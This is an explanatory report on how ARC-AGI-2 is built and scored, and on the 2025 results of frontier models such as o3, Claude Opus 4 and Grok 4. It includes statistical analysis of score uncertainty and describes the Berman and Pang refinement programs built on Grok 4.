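# Frontier model results on ARC-AGI-2 during 2025

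## What ARC-AGI-2 asks and how a score is made

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of grid puzzles that test how well an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 2024 by AI researcher François Chollet and software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released it in March 2025. Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, has the same format. Chollet published it in 2019 with an argument that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, whatever skills it already has.

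In the launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models that answer straight away scored 0%, while reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought first, scored in the single digits. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the best model nine months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. How much that increase means depends first on what the puzzles require and how ARC Prize calculates the score.

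### The puzzles

Each task is a puzzle that opens with a few solved examples, typically three. Each example is a pair of grids: an input and the output that results from applying an unstated rule to it. The solver then gets a test input and must produce the output. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and every cell has one of ten colours. People see the grids as coloured squares, while language models get them as rows of integers from 0 to 9, in the file format described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. Solving a task requires what Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, call core knowledge (counting, symmetry, the idea that objects persist, and a sense of which things touch), but no language or facts about the world.

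Here is an invented task, far smaller than the real ones, with 0 for the black background.

```
             input          output

example 1    0 0 3          0 0 0
             0 0 0    ->    0 0 0
             0 0 0          0 0 3

example 2    5 0 0          0 0 0
             0 0 0    ->    0 0 0
             0 0 0          5 0 0

test         0 4 0
             0 0 0    ->    ?
             7 0 0
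```

At least three rules explain the first example. The coloured cell may fall to the bottom, the grid may flip upside down, or the grid may make a quarter turn clockwise. The second example eliminates the quarter turn, which would have carried the 5 to the top right corner. Falling and flipping both survive, and on the test input they give different answers. A solver that tries the flip first and the fall second hands in these two grids:

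```
attempt 1    7 0 0          attempt 2    0 0 0
             0 0 0                       0 0 0
             0 4 0                       7 4 0
```

The rule behind this puzzle is falling, so the first attempt is wrong, the second is right, and the solver gets full credit. Allowing two attempts per test grid is called pass@2. ARC Prize justifies the second attempt by pointing to this kind of ambiguity, which some tasks contain on purpose and others perhaps by mistake. It also gave its human testers two attempts.

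An answer counts only if it matches the correct output grid exactly. The solver has to choose the height and width of the output as well as its colours, and a 20 by 20 answer with 399 correct cells scores zero. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that the median input in the published evaluation tasks has 361 cells, the size of a 19 by 19 grid, and that the output differs in shape from the input in about 30% of the pairs. Large grids and changes of shape leave plenty of room for such errors. In one task the solver must crop the picture to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that has its shape.

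### Why the foundation replaced ARC-AGI-1

Work on a second version began in late 2021, about three years before any model came close to solving the first. One reason was that brute-force search could solve much of the first version, though it involves little of the abstraction Chollet had set out to measure. A brute-force solver tries combinations of ready-made grid operations, such as flipping, cropping and recolouring, until one reproduces all the examples. A program of this kind won the first public contest, held on the data-science platform Kaggle in 2020, with a score of only 20%. But when Chollet and colleagues pooled that year's entries, they found that 49% of the hidden tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly through variants of the same search.

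The hidden tasks had also been used for too long. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100, and the organisers gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. An entrant who changes a program and sees its score rise learns something about the hidden tasks, and this information accumulates over thousands of submissions.

In late 2024, the foundation tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The model scored 76% at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Two people had scored 97% and 98% on the original hidden tasks, so the gap between o3-preview and human scores was too small to distinguish the models that would follow.

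The new version keeps the same format but changes the tasks. The foundation removed every evaluation task that an entrant had solved in the 2020 contest and wrote new ones to target weaknesses it had observed in reasoning models, such as trouble with several interacting rules. The grids are generally larger and hold more objects. The two hidden evaluation sets grew from 100 tasks each to 120, while the public one shrank from 400 to 120. The foundation tested candidate tasks on about 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people could solve. It then divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the sets.

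That last change fixed a fault in ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists the 2020 winner at 39% on the published evaluation tasks and 17% on unpublished ones. Some of that gap may come from tuning to the published tasks, but Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that those tasks were easier. The same program scores 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, partly because the foundation had removed the tasks that such programs were known to solve. Still, the same search clearly can't solve most of the replacements.

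### Four data sets and one official score

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Practice and model training; difficulty varies widely |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-private | 120 | The foundation, and model providers through their interfaces | Official scores of commercial models; live Kaggle standings |
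| Private | 120 | The foundation and a few trusted parties | Final Kaggle scores |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the training set as 400 tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1, but the public repository has 1,000 training tasks, including both old and new ones.

Developers can train on anything public, either deliberately or by scraping the web, so a good score on the 120 published tasks may partly reflect memorisation. The private set avoids that problem but can't be used for commercial models. GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, runs only on machines that OpenAI controls, so anyone testing it has to send the puzzles there. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set as a compromise. Its testing policy requires providers to agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges there that some leakage may still build up, which is why it calls the set "semi-private". When it introduced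 the "verified" label, ARC Prize explained that it recognises a score as verified only if it ran the test itself on hidden tasks.

The policy also sets the testing conditions. The model receives the task and returns a grid, by default without web search or code execution. The foundation runs each configuration once rather than averaging several runs. A run may cost at most $10,000, or about $83 a task, which would have excluded o3-preview even at its cheaper setting. A task counts as wrong if the model gives no answer, according to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also apply to the older sets.

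What the policy leaves open is the credit for a task with more than one test grid. Such tasks are common: of those that the foundation tried on people, 68% had a single test grid, 29% had two, and the rest had three or four. By the definition in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the repository of public tasks, a solver has solved a task only when every test grid is right. The scoring metric is more lenient. *ArcMemo* (2025) contains it as a formula and Nguyen and Trinh describe it in words. A task earns the fraction of its test grids for which at least one of the two attempts is exact, and the score is the mean of those fractions. If task *i* has *t*ᵢ test grids and the solver gets *c*ᵢ of them right, then over 120 tasks

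score = (1/120) × Σ (*c*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ)

Published scores support this. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a cheaper version of GPT-5.2 Pro, has an official score of 52.9%, which matches 63.5 tasks out of 120. Whole tasks cannot produce that score, because 63 would give 52.5% and 64 would give 53.3%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* describes the Kaggle rule slightly differently, as an average across all test outputs. Read literally, that would give a task with two test grids twice the weight of a task with one. Land's result suggests that tasks have equal weight. His solver, which collects candidate answers from several models and has a model judge between them, scored 76.11% on the public evaluation set. That equals 91⅓ of the 120 tasks, but no whole number of the set's 172 test grids gives 76.11%.

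### What 120 tasks can resolve

One task is worth 0.83 of a percentage point, so small differences between scores rest on very few puzzles. To put a size on the uncertainty, treat the 120 tasks as a random draw from the far larger stock of puzzles that the designers could have written in the same style. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out the statistics of model tests on this footing. Suppose a model would solve a share *p* of the whole stock. Each task in the draw is then like a coin that comes up "right" with probability *p*. One such coin has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the mean of 120 independent ones has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/120. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and *p*:

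standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / 120 )

Near 50% this comes to 4.6 points, and near 3% to 1.6 points. Partial credit shrinks it slightly.

GPT-5.2 Pro's 54.2% and GPT-5.2 Thinking's 52.9% are 1.3 points apart, or about one and a half tasks. If the errors of the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 6.4 points. That figure is too high, because both models faced the same tasks and a hard puzzle tends to be hard for both. But even in the extreme case, where the models did equally well on 118 tasks and Pro did better on the other two, chance alone would favor the same model on both tasks half the time, just as two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. The two scores therefore don't justify ranking one model above the other. The rise from 3% in the spring of 2025 to 54.2% in December, by contrast, is more than ten times its standard error.

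Some of the uncertainty comes from the models, which do not answer the same way every time. Nguyen and Trinh repeatedly ran identical configurations of a small model for grid puzzles on the semi-private set, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Runs with similar totals can also pass different tasks. In *PotARCin* (2026), two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, under a more demanding test than the official one, passed 185 and 188 tasks, but only 146 tasks passed in both. The formula above already includes this noise. On the leaderboard, a model's best score is likely to be somewhat lucky, because the foundation often tests a model only once at each of several levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks.

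The same arithmetic suggests that one of the foundation's own checks may be too strict. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page says that a solver that has not overfitted should score within one point of its result on one evaluation set when tested on another. Under the current policy, the foundation accepts an outside program's score only if its public and semi-private results agree to within 3 points. If the two sets were independent random draws, a solver near 50% that had not overfitted would fail this check more often than not. Matching the sets by human difficulty should narrow the spread, though human difficulty is only a rough guide to what a model finds hard. Land's solver, which scored 76.1% on the public tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, would narrowly fail the current check, although the foundation had verified it.

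Chollet and colleagues do not generally treat scores below 5%, or six tasks, as meaningful, because such scores probably come from "noise-level heuristics or incidental pattern fits". Sampling error lends this rule some support, because a measured 3%, between three and four tasks, is compatible at the 95% level with a true rate of about 1% to 8%. Colouring a 361-cell grid at random would match the answer once in 10³⁶¹ tries, so a model at 3% did produce a few correct grids, but it may have used a shortcut that happened to fit rather than found the rule. In May 2025 every system in Chollet and colleagues' table of leading scores was at 3.0% or lower, and the brute-force program from 2020 scored 1.6%, above the 0.9% of OpenAI's o1-pro reasoning model.

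## The reasoning models of spring 2025: o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, along with the first scores on it and the same systems' scores on ARC-AGI-1.

| System | What it is | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview (low compute) | Early version of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% | about 4% (estimate) | $200 |
| ARChitects | Winner of the 2024 Kaggle contest | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
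| o1-pro | OpenAI reasoning model | about 50% | about 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| R1 and R1-Zero | Reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| o3-mini-high | Small OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI model that answers straight away | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

Every system scored less than a tenth of its score on ARC-AGI-1. The highest measured score was 3%, by ARChitects, a program built for a contest with a tight computing budget. R1's 0.3% is about a third of one task, which is consistent with getting one grid right in a task that has three.

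### The estimate for o3-preview

ARC Prize had no access to o3-preview in March, so it used the model's December 2024 answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks that it had since reused in ARC-AGI-2. It estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 at low compute and perhaps as much as 15% to 20% at high compute, for thousands of dollars a task.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the two settings. The model produced 6 samples per task at low compute and 1,024 at high compute, which used about 172 times as much computation. Each sample is a separate chain of thought, and a vote or similar rule presumably picked the final answers. The same post suggested that the model might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even at high compute, so the March estimate was much lower.

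The estimate may still have been too high, because the carried-over tasks are a poor sample of the new set, which also includes tasks written to defeat reasoning models. Nobody could check the estimate afterwards. OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, but confirmed to the foundation that it was not the December model, o3-preview. The released o3 could read images, had less computation available per answer, and had been tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but said it had not trained the released model directly on them.

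Even the cost of o3-preview is uncertain. ARC Prize has revised its estimates for the December runs as OpenAI published new prices. Its latest figures are $26 per task at low compute and $4,560 at high compute, down from $200 and $20,000. At $26 per task, the low-compute run would fit within ARC Prize's current spending limit.

### Scores from April to June

The table below gives measured results for that spring's models and a few older ones. The last column shows each ARC-AGI-2 score as a number of tasks out of 120.

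| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (16,000 thinking tokens) | 35.7% | 8.6% | 10.3 |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | 6.5% | 7.8 |
| o4-mini (high) | 58.7% | 6.1% | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (16,000 thinking tokens) | 40.0% | 5.9% | 7.1 |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | 4.9% | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 33.0% | 3.8% | 4.6 |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | 3.6 |
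| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% | 3.6 |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% | 2.9 |
| o3 (low) | 41% | 1.9% | 2.3 |
| o4-mini (low) | 21% | 1.6% | 1.9 |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% | 1.1 |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published on 22 April, first reported the results for o3 and the smaller o4-mini at low and medium effort. At high effort, both models failed to return an answer for most tasks. o3 answered 15 of the 120 tasks and got about one right, while o4-mini answered 11 and got about two right. ARC Prize disclosed these results as 6% and 18% of the answers returned, but kept them off the leaderboard because the answered tasks were not a fair sample. Earlier answers were right more often than later ones, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones the models also failed at lower effort.

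Complete runs later showed that this caution was justified. In April, o3 had solved 82% of the 37 ARC-AGI-1 tasks it returned, and o4-mini had solved 89% of the 29 it returned. Over all 100 tasks, they scored 60.8% and 58.7%. On ARC-AGI-2, o4-mini's score fell from 18% to 6.1%, while o3's early result of one success in 15 was, by chance, close to its final 6.5%.

ARC Prize published those complete runs in June in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, along with the first results for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. On 20 May, two days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Chollet and colleagues had announced that no leading model scored above 5% on ARC-AGI-2, although comparable models routinely scored between 20% and 50% on ARC-AGI-1.

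Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4*, a page from a research group that collects benchmark results, still lists the model at 9% on ARC-AGI-2, consistent with the earlier 8.6%, and o3 at 7%. On ARC-AGI-1, it lists Opus 4 at 36% and o3 at 61%. These are almost certainly the foundation's own numbers, rounded, so the page confirms the recorded score but is not a second measurement.

Longer thinking seems to have helped. Both o3 and o4-mini scored higher at medium effort than at low, and higher still at high effort. If effort made no difference, both models would show this order by chance only once in 36 times. The gain from medium to high effort must come from tasks that the models could not solve at medium effort, because the April analysis found that on tasks o3 solved at both levels, high effort only used more tokens to reach the same answer.

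### Why one model has several scores

o3-mini-high stood at 0.0% in the launch table and at 3.0% in the table that Chollet and colleagues dated 14 May. Neither publication explains the change. Luck could account for it, but not comfortably: a model that truly solves 3% of such tasks would miss all 120 about once in 40 runs. Missing answers, which count as wrong, are another candidate. In June ARC Prize reported consistent timeouts at higher reasoning limits, because its test software kept a connection open and waited for each finished reply. The model's ARC-AGI-1 score barely moved in the meantime, from 35% to 34.5%, so whatever went wrong in March affected mainly the harder tasks, on which models think longest.

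Other discrepancies have simpler causes. o1-pro fell from about 50% to 23.3% on ARC-AGI-1 because the March figure was an estimate from partial results and the May figure came from a run at low effort. ARChitects went from 53.5% to 56.0% because the first score was on the private tasks and the second was on the semi-private ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of the Claude 4 models, has 21.2% on ARC-AGI-1 in the May table, with a thinking limit of 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI's page lists 29%, probably from a run with a higher limit. ARC Prize sets up a separate configuration for each reasoning level and token limit, so a score is hard to interpret without its setting.

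R1's score rose from 0.3% in March to 1.3% in June, a difference of about one task. DeepSeek had released an update to the model on 28 May, and it is unclear which version the June score is for. The June post lists the old and new versions separately for ARC-AGI-1 but has only one R1 entry for ARC-AGI-2.

The smallest discrepancy is probably due to rounding. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a spring 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that ARC Prize's April analysis listed o3 (medium) at 2.9% and o4-mini (medium) at 2.3%, while the leaderboard listed them at 3.0% and 2.4%. The difference of a tenth of a point is an eighth of a task, less than the credit for one grid in a task with four. The same analysis gives o4-mini's 41.8% on ARC-AGI-1 as 41% in the text and 42% in the table, so ARC Prize seems to have truncated some scores and rounded others.

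### What the ranking can and cannot show

Opus 4 leads o3 (high) by 2.1 points, or two and a half tasks. The standard error of that difference is about 3.4 points if the errors in the two scores are independent. Even the gap between Opus 4 and o3-pro, four places lower, is weak evidence that Opus 4 is the better model. If that gap came from four tasks that only Opus 4 solved, two equally good models would still produce a split that lopsided one time in eight.

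o3-pro is a version of o3 that spends more computation on each answer. At $7.55 a task, it cost nine times as much as o3 (high), yet it scored lower than o3 on both benchmarks. The extra computation may not have helped on these puzzles, but the scores differ by only one or two tasks in a hundred, so the ranking of the OpenAI models could also be due to chance.

The scores do separate the top group from models that answer straight away. Two such models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.0% in June, as GPT-4.5 had in March. A model that solved 8.6% of such tasks on average would almost never miss all 120.

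The two benchmarks rank Opus 4 and o3 in opposite orders. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 (high) leads by 25 points, more than three and a half times the standard error, so that lead is real. Opus 4's lead on ARC-AGI-2 may be due to chance. Still, if Opus 4 had kept the same fraction of its ARC-AGI-1 score on ARC-AGI-2 as o3 did, it would have scored only 3.8%, which is between four and five tasks, but it solved about ten. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5.9% on ARC-AGI-2, also kept a larger fraction of its score than o3, though by a smaller margin than Opus 4. Anthropic's models may have done relatively better on the newer puzzles, but one run of each model is weak evidence.

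ARC Prize sensibly concluded in June that ARC-AGI-1 should be used to compare current models and ARC-AGI-2 to detect a breakthrough. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-mini (high) scored 34.5% and o3 (medium) scored 53.0%, while both scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

### "Common and complete failure"

In June, ARC Prize concluded that every reasoning system had suffered "common and complete failure" on ARC-AGI-2. All the major laboratories had adopted long chains of thought. Their systems could use more computation by letting one chain run longer, by grading and recombining pieces of reasoning, or by running many chains in parallel and taking a vote. Combining these methods raised accuracy but sharply reduced efficiency. Because systems from different companies all did badly on the new puzzles, the foundation inferred that they shared a limitation and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would require new ideas.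 It expected the most promising ideas to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that reproduces the examples.

Chollet and colleagues state that log-linear scaling, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points, is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2. In the o3-preview estimate, raising the score from 4% to between 15% and 20% took 172 times the computation. That is 2.2 tenfold increases, or 5 to 7 points for each. At that rate, reaching the 85% threshold for the foundation's grand prize would take another 9 to 14 tenfold increases, starting from a price of thousands of dollars a task.

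"Complete" was too strong even in June, because four of the systems in the foundation's table scored above its own 5% noise threshold. The inference to a shared limitation was also weaker than it looked, because any group of models will score uniformly low on a test that is too hard for all of them. It is hard to tell from such scores how close the models are to succeeding. For example, if a puzzle requires ten correct steps, a solver that gets each step right 75% of the time will solve about 6% of such puzzles, while one that does so 90% of the time will solve about 35%. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore raise scores enough to look like a breakthrough.

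Scores began to climb within weeks. In July, xAI launched Grok 4, which scored 15.9%, nearly double the score of Claude Opus 4 according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. The foundation's president told Scientific American that it had checked the result on data xAI could not see (*New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*). Grok 4 was a working product, and its score fell within the range estimated for o3-preview at high compute. It cost $2 to $4 a task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, or roughly a thousandth of o3-preview's price. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 9.9% in August, but by 5 December, ARC Prize (2025) had verified 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task. Opus 4 had cost $1.93, so Anthropic more than quadrupled its score in about six months at nearly the same cost per task.

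ARC Prize was therefore right that spending more on the same models would not be enough, but if it meant that the laboratories' general approach had stalled, it was wrong. In December the foundation wrote that the accuracy gap on puzzles of this format was now "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", while closing the efficiency gap still required new science. It continued to hold that AGI would need new ideas. The laboratories may have found such ideas in the meantime, which would support the June reading, but that is hard to test because they don't publish their methods, as ARC Prize had complained in June. A stronger defence is that later models had simply seen more puzzles of this kind, which the foundation suspected by December. Whatever the explanation, by November 2026 the best score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8%.

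The Effective Altruism Forum post cited o3's 3% score as clear evidence that current models were far from human-level general intelligence, and its author said they would not be surprised if the top score was still below 60% on 1 January 2026. The score was still below 60%, as the author noted in a later comment, but only by six points. The same post predicted that models would be only "somewhat better" in two years, but the top score on this benchmark rose from 3% to 54% in eight months.

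## Grok 4 and the search programs built on it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the reasoning model Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The launch announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), put its ARC-AGI-2 score at 15.9%, while later tables give 16.0%. Both figures probably come from the same run. A total of 19⅙ tasks, for example, is 15.97%, which truncates to 15.9% and rounds to 16.0%.

The run cost $2.17 per task, according to a table reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). The entry is labeled "Grok 4 (Thinking)". Unlike the entries for o3 and Claude Opus 4, it includes no effort level or token limit, so Grok 4 has a single score. xAI also launched Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel on the same problem, but credited the ARC-AGI-2 result to the ordinary Grok 4.

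Grok 4 was the first model to score clearly above the foundation's 5% noise threshold. A model with a true solve rate of 5% would solve at least ten tasks, as Opus 4 did, in about one run in 13, but would solve at least 19, as Grok 4 did, in fewer than one run in 100,000. Grok 4's 7.3-point lead over Opus 4 is less certain, at 1.7 standard errors if the errors in the two scores are independent.

### What xAI disclosed about the training

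Language models first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good results. This works best where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

For Grok 4, xAI ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors. It reported making the training six times more efficient and using over ten times as much computation as before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* identifies the baseline for the tenfold increase as Grok 3, the previous model. xAI also expanded its set of checkable problems from mainly mathematics and code to "many more domains".

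At the launch event, Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, R&D World reported. But if pretraining stayed the same size and reinforcement learning grew tenfold to equal it, total computation would have less than doubled between Grok 3 and Grok 4, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining computation. Musk may have been comparing different stages of training, or Grok 4's pretraining may have been larger too.

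xAI published no totals that would settle this, nor did it disclose the model's size or the sources of its data. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that the model also came without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's testing and risks. A card dated 20 August followed, to which xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) links. In December, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero for disclosing its data sources and the amount of computation, although much of the evidence it cites concerns Grok 3.

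xAI did not identify the "many more domains" in its announcement, and this is the most important missing detail because they may have included the public ARC training tasks. Software can check the answers to those tasks, so they would suit this kind of training well, and OpenAI had used them for o3-preview. The scores also don't isolate the effect of the extra reinforcement learning, because the Grok 3 version that scored 0.0% in June answers without thinking first. The rise to 16% therefore combines the benefit of thinking with the benefit of more training.

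### How Berman's program works

In September 2025 two individual entrants, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, got much higher scores from Grok 4 without changing the model. Each wrote a refinement program, which is outside software that calls a model repeatedly, checks its proposed rules against the solved examples and prompts it for better ones. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes Berman's procedure for each task.

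1. Grok 4 looks for the rule behind the solved examples and writes it down as instructions in plain English. The program collects 30 such candidates.
2. Further calls to Grok 4 apply each candidate to the inputs of the solved examples, as if they were test inputs. Because the correct outputs are known, the program can score each candidate by how many examples it reproduces, with partial credit for correct cells.
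3. If no candidate reproduces every example, the program sends the five best back to Grok 4 for revision, one at a time. Each goes with the grids it produced, the correct grids and a map of the cells where they differ.
4. If there is still no perfect candidate, the program puts the five best into a single prompt. Grok 4 then writes five new candidates that try to combine what worked in each.
5. The surviving instructions, applied to the test input, produce the two answers.

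Berman does not explain how the program picks those two answers. A later program of the same kind by the AI company Imbue (2026) submits the two best-scoring outputs that differ from each other.

The small invented puzzle from the start of this report shows how the checking works. In its first example, a coloured cell moves from the top right corner to the bottom right. Suppose one candidate is "turn the grid a quarter turn clockwise". It reproduces the first example, but in the second it puts the 5 in the top right corner instead of the bottom left, so only seven of the nine cells are correct. The map of differences shows Grok 4 where the rule failed, and a revision might replace the turn with a flip. "Flip the grid upside down" reproduces both examples, but so does the true rule, "coloured cells fall to the bottom". Checking against the examples can't separate the two rules, so the program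 gets the puzzle right only if it has found both and submits an answer from each.

A task that goes through every stage produces at most 40 candidates: 30 originals, five individual revisions and five combined ones. Berman reports that combining does not always help, because on many tasks more than two sets of instructions in one prompt exceed the model's length limit, and even when they fit, the extra material can distract the model. The final design still combines five. Berman does not report how many tasks were solved at each stage, so it is unclear how much this last step contributes.

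### Why the rules are in English

Berman had won first place on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, with 53.6%, using a similar program in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python functions. Code has the advantage that a computer can run it on the examples almost for free and get the same result every time. But Berman found that many rules in ARC-AGI-2 were too complicated to write as anything but long, fragile code. In one task, the solver must rescale coloured objects and fit each into the hole with its shape. That rule takes one sentence to explain in English, but a function has to define what counts as an object, a hole and a matching shape.

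A model has to carry out the English instructions and can make mistakes, so a correct rule may fail the check because Grok 4 miscounted a row. Berman told the newsletter Roko's Basilisk that the switch to English became possible once models were strong enough to reason about such descriptions and verify them. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis's account of another attempt at a solver, says that Berman's method would not have worked with any model weaker than Grok 4.

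Checking rules written in English also takes a lot of computation. With three solved examples per task, testing 40 candidate rules means applying a rule to a grid 120 times, and Grok 4 has to produce a whole grid each time.

### Pang's library of programs

Pang kept Python and tried to make the search more efficient. Berman's 2024 program could generate up to 500 functions for a task but carried nothing over to the next one. Pang argues in the write-up in the *arc_agi* code repository that this wastes work, because a system that has worked out gravity in one puzzle should be able to use it in another.

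Pang's program therefore keeps a library of programs written for earlier tasks. The idea comes from DreamCoder, a 2020 system that alternates between solving problems and adding useful routines to its library. DreamCoder extracts the components its solutions share, whereas Pang's library stores whole programs. A program can enter the library without having solved its task, as long as it was the best of those Grok 4 returned.

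For each new task, the software runs every program in the library on the solved examples. It gives each program two scores, one for the number of examples it reproduces exactly and one for the average share of correct cells. It then draws two programs at random, favoring those with higher scores, and shows them to Grok 4 along with the differences between their outputs and the correct ones. The random draw prevents the same few programs from dominating the search. Grok 4 writes new programs, and the software adds the best one to the library.

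Pang filled the library by running the system once over the 1,000 public training tasks, asking for one program per task. This yielded 538 programs because some calls timed out or returned invalid code. In the official run, the system made two passes over the 120 semi-private tasks and asked for five programs per task in each pass. Programs written for one semi-private task could help with later ones, and the second pass could build on the first. This leaked no answers because the software scored programs only on the solved examples.

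### Scores and costs

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists both results as verified on the semi-private set, with total costs of $3,648 for Berman's run and $476 for Pang's. Over 120 tasks, that is $30.40 per task for Berman and about $3.97 for Pang.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 alone | 66.7% | $1.01 | 16.0% | 19.2 | $2.17 |
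| Pang | 77.1% | $2.56 | 26.0% | 31.2 | $3.97 |
| Berman | 79.6% | $8.42 | 29.4% | 35.3 | $30.40 |

The only cost Berman's post gives is $8.42, which is for ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Berman's program cost 14 times as much as Grok 4 alone, while Pang's cost less than twice as much as Grok 4 alone. Pang's total may leave out the 1,000 calls that filled the library. At the official run's average of about 40 cents a call, they would have added a one-time cost of roughly $400.

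Pang's program solved 12 more tasks than plain Grok 4 for an extra $216, or $18 per additional task. Berman's solved four more than Pang's for another $3,172, or nearly $800 per additional task, so Pang's was clearly the better value. The results also don't show that Berman's was more accurate, because its 3.4-point lead has a standard error of almost 6 points.

Both entrants chose Grok 4 because it was the best model in their tests, according to TechRound. Kellogg attributes Berman's result to a mixture of models from five companies, but Berman mentions only Grok 4 in his account.

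### Finding a rule and recognising it

If Berman's account is right, Grok 4 produced both the 16% and 29.4% scores. It could evidently find the right rule for many puzzles it usually got wrong, but it did not reliably select that rule by itself.

Suppose that Grok 4 finds the right rule for some puzzle in 5% of its attempts. With two attempts, it has about a 10% chance of finding the rule at least once. With 30 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The solver may submit only two answers, so it has to pick out the right rule from those 30 attempts. It can do this by testing each rule on the puzzle's solved examples, because a wrong rule will rarely reproduce all of them.

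Plain Grok 4 has the same examples in its prompt and could check its rule against them while it thinks. Berman's experience suggests why this check often fails. Among more than 100,000 records of models' reasoning, Berman found cases in which a model thought for 20 minutes and then confidently called a plainly asymmetrical object symmetrical. An outside program compares the grids cell by cell, so a confident mistake like this gets no credit.

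Selection probably doesn't fully explain the results, since both programs also give Grok 4 information about its errors, and some of the successful rules may have depended on it. The evidence is mixed. Pang found that showing the model its failed outputs helped significantly in trials on 40 of the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, ran a larger test on 400 tasks, using DeepSeek V3.2 without extended thinking. Removing the feedback on failed examples lowered their program's score by only 0.75 points. The number of independent attempts to describe the pattern mattered much more. If Grok 4 behaves similarly, most of Berman's gain came from the 30 original candidates and the check, and little from the revisions.

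In the same experiment, choosing candidates by their fit to the examples achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice would have, so most of the remaining failures were puzzles for which the model had never written a correct rule. Moghe and Chin then let the program start a fresh search whenever its current idea failed badly, and the score rose from 57.5% to 67.25%. The benchmark was easier and the model was different, but a lack of correct candidates is also a plausible explanation for the 70% of ARC-AGI-2 that Berman's program missed. Grok 4 may have had no correct rule among its 40 candidates, in which case better checking would not have helped. Some failures may have a different cause, such as a correct English rule that Grok 4 could not apply to a large grid.

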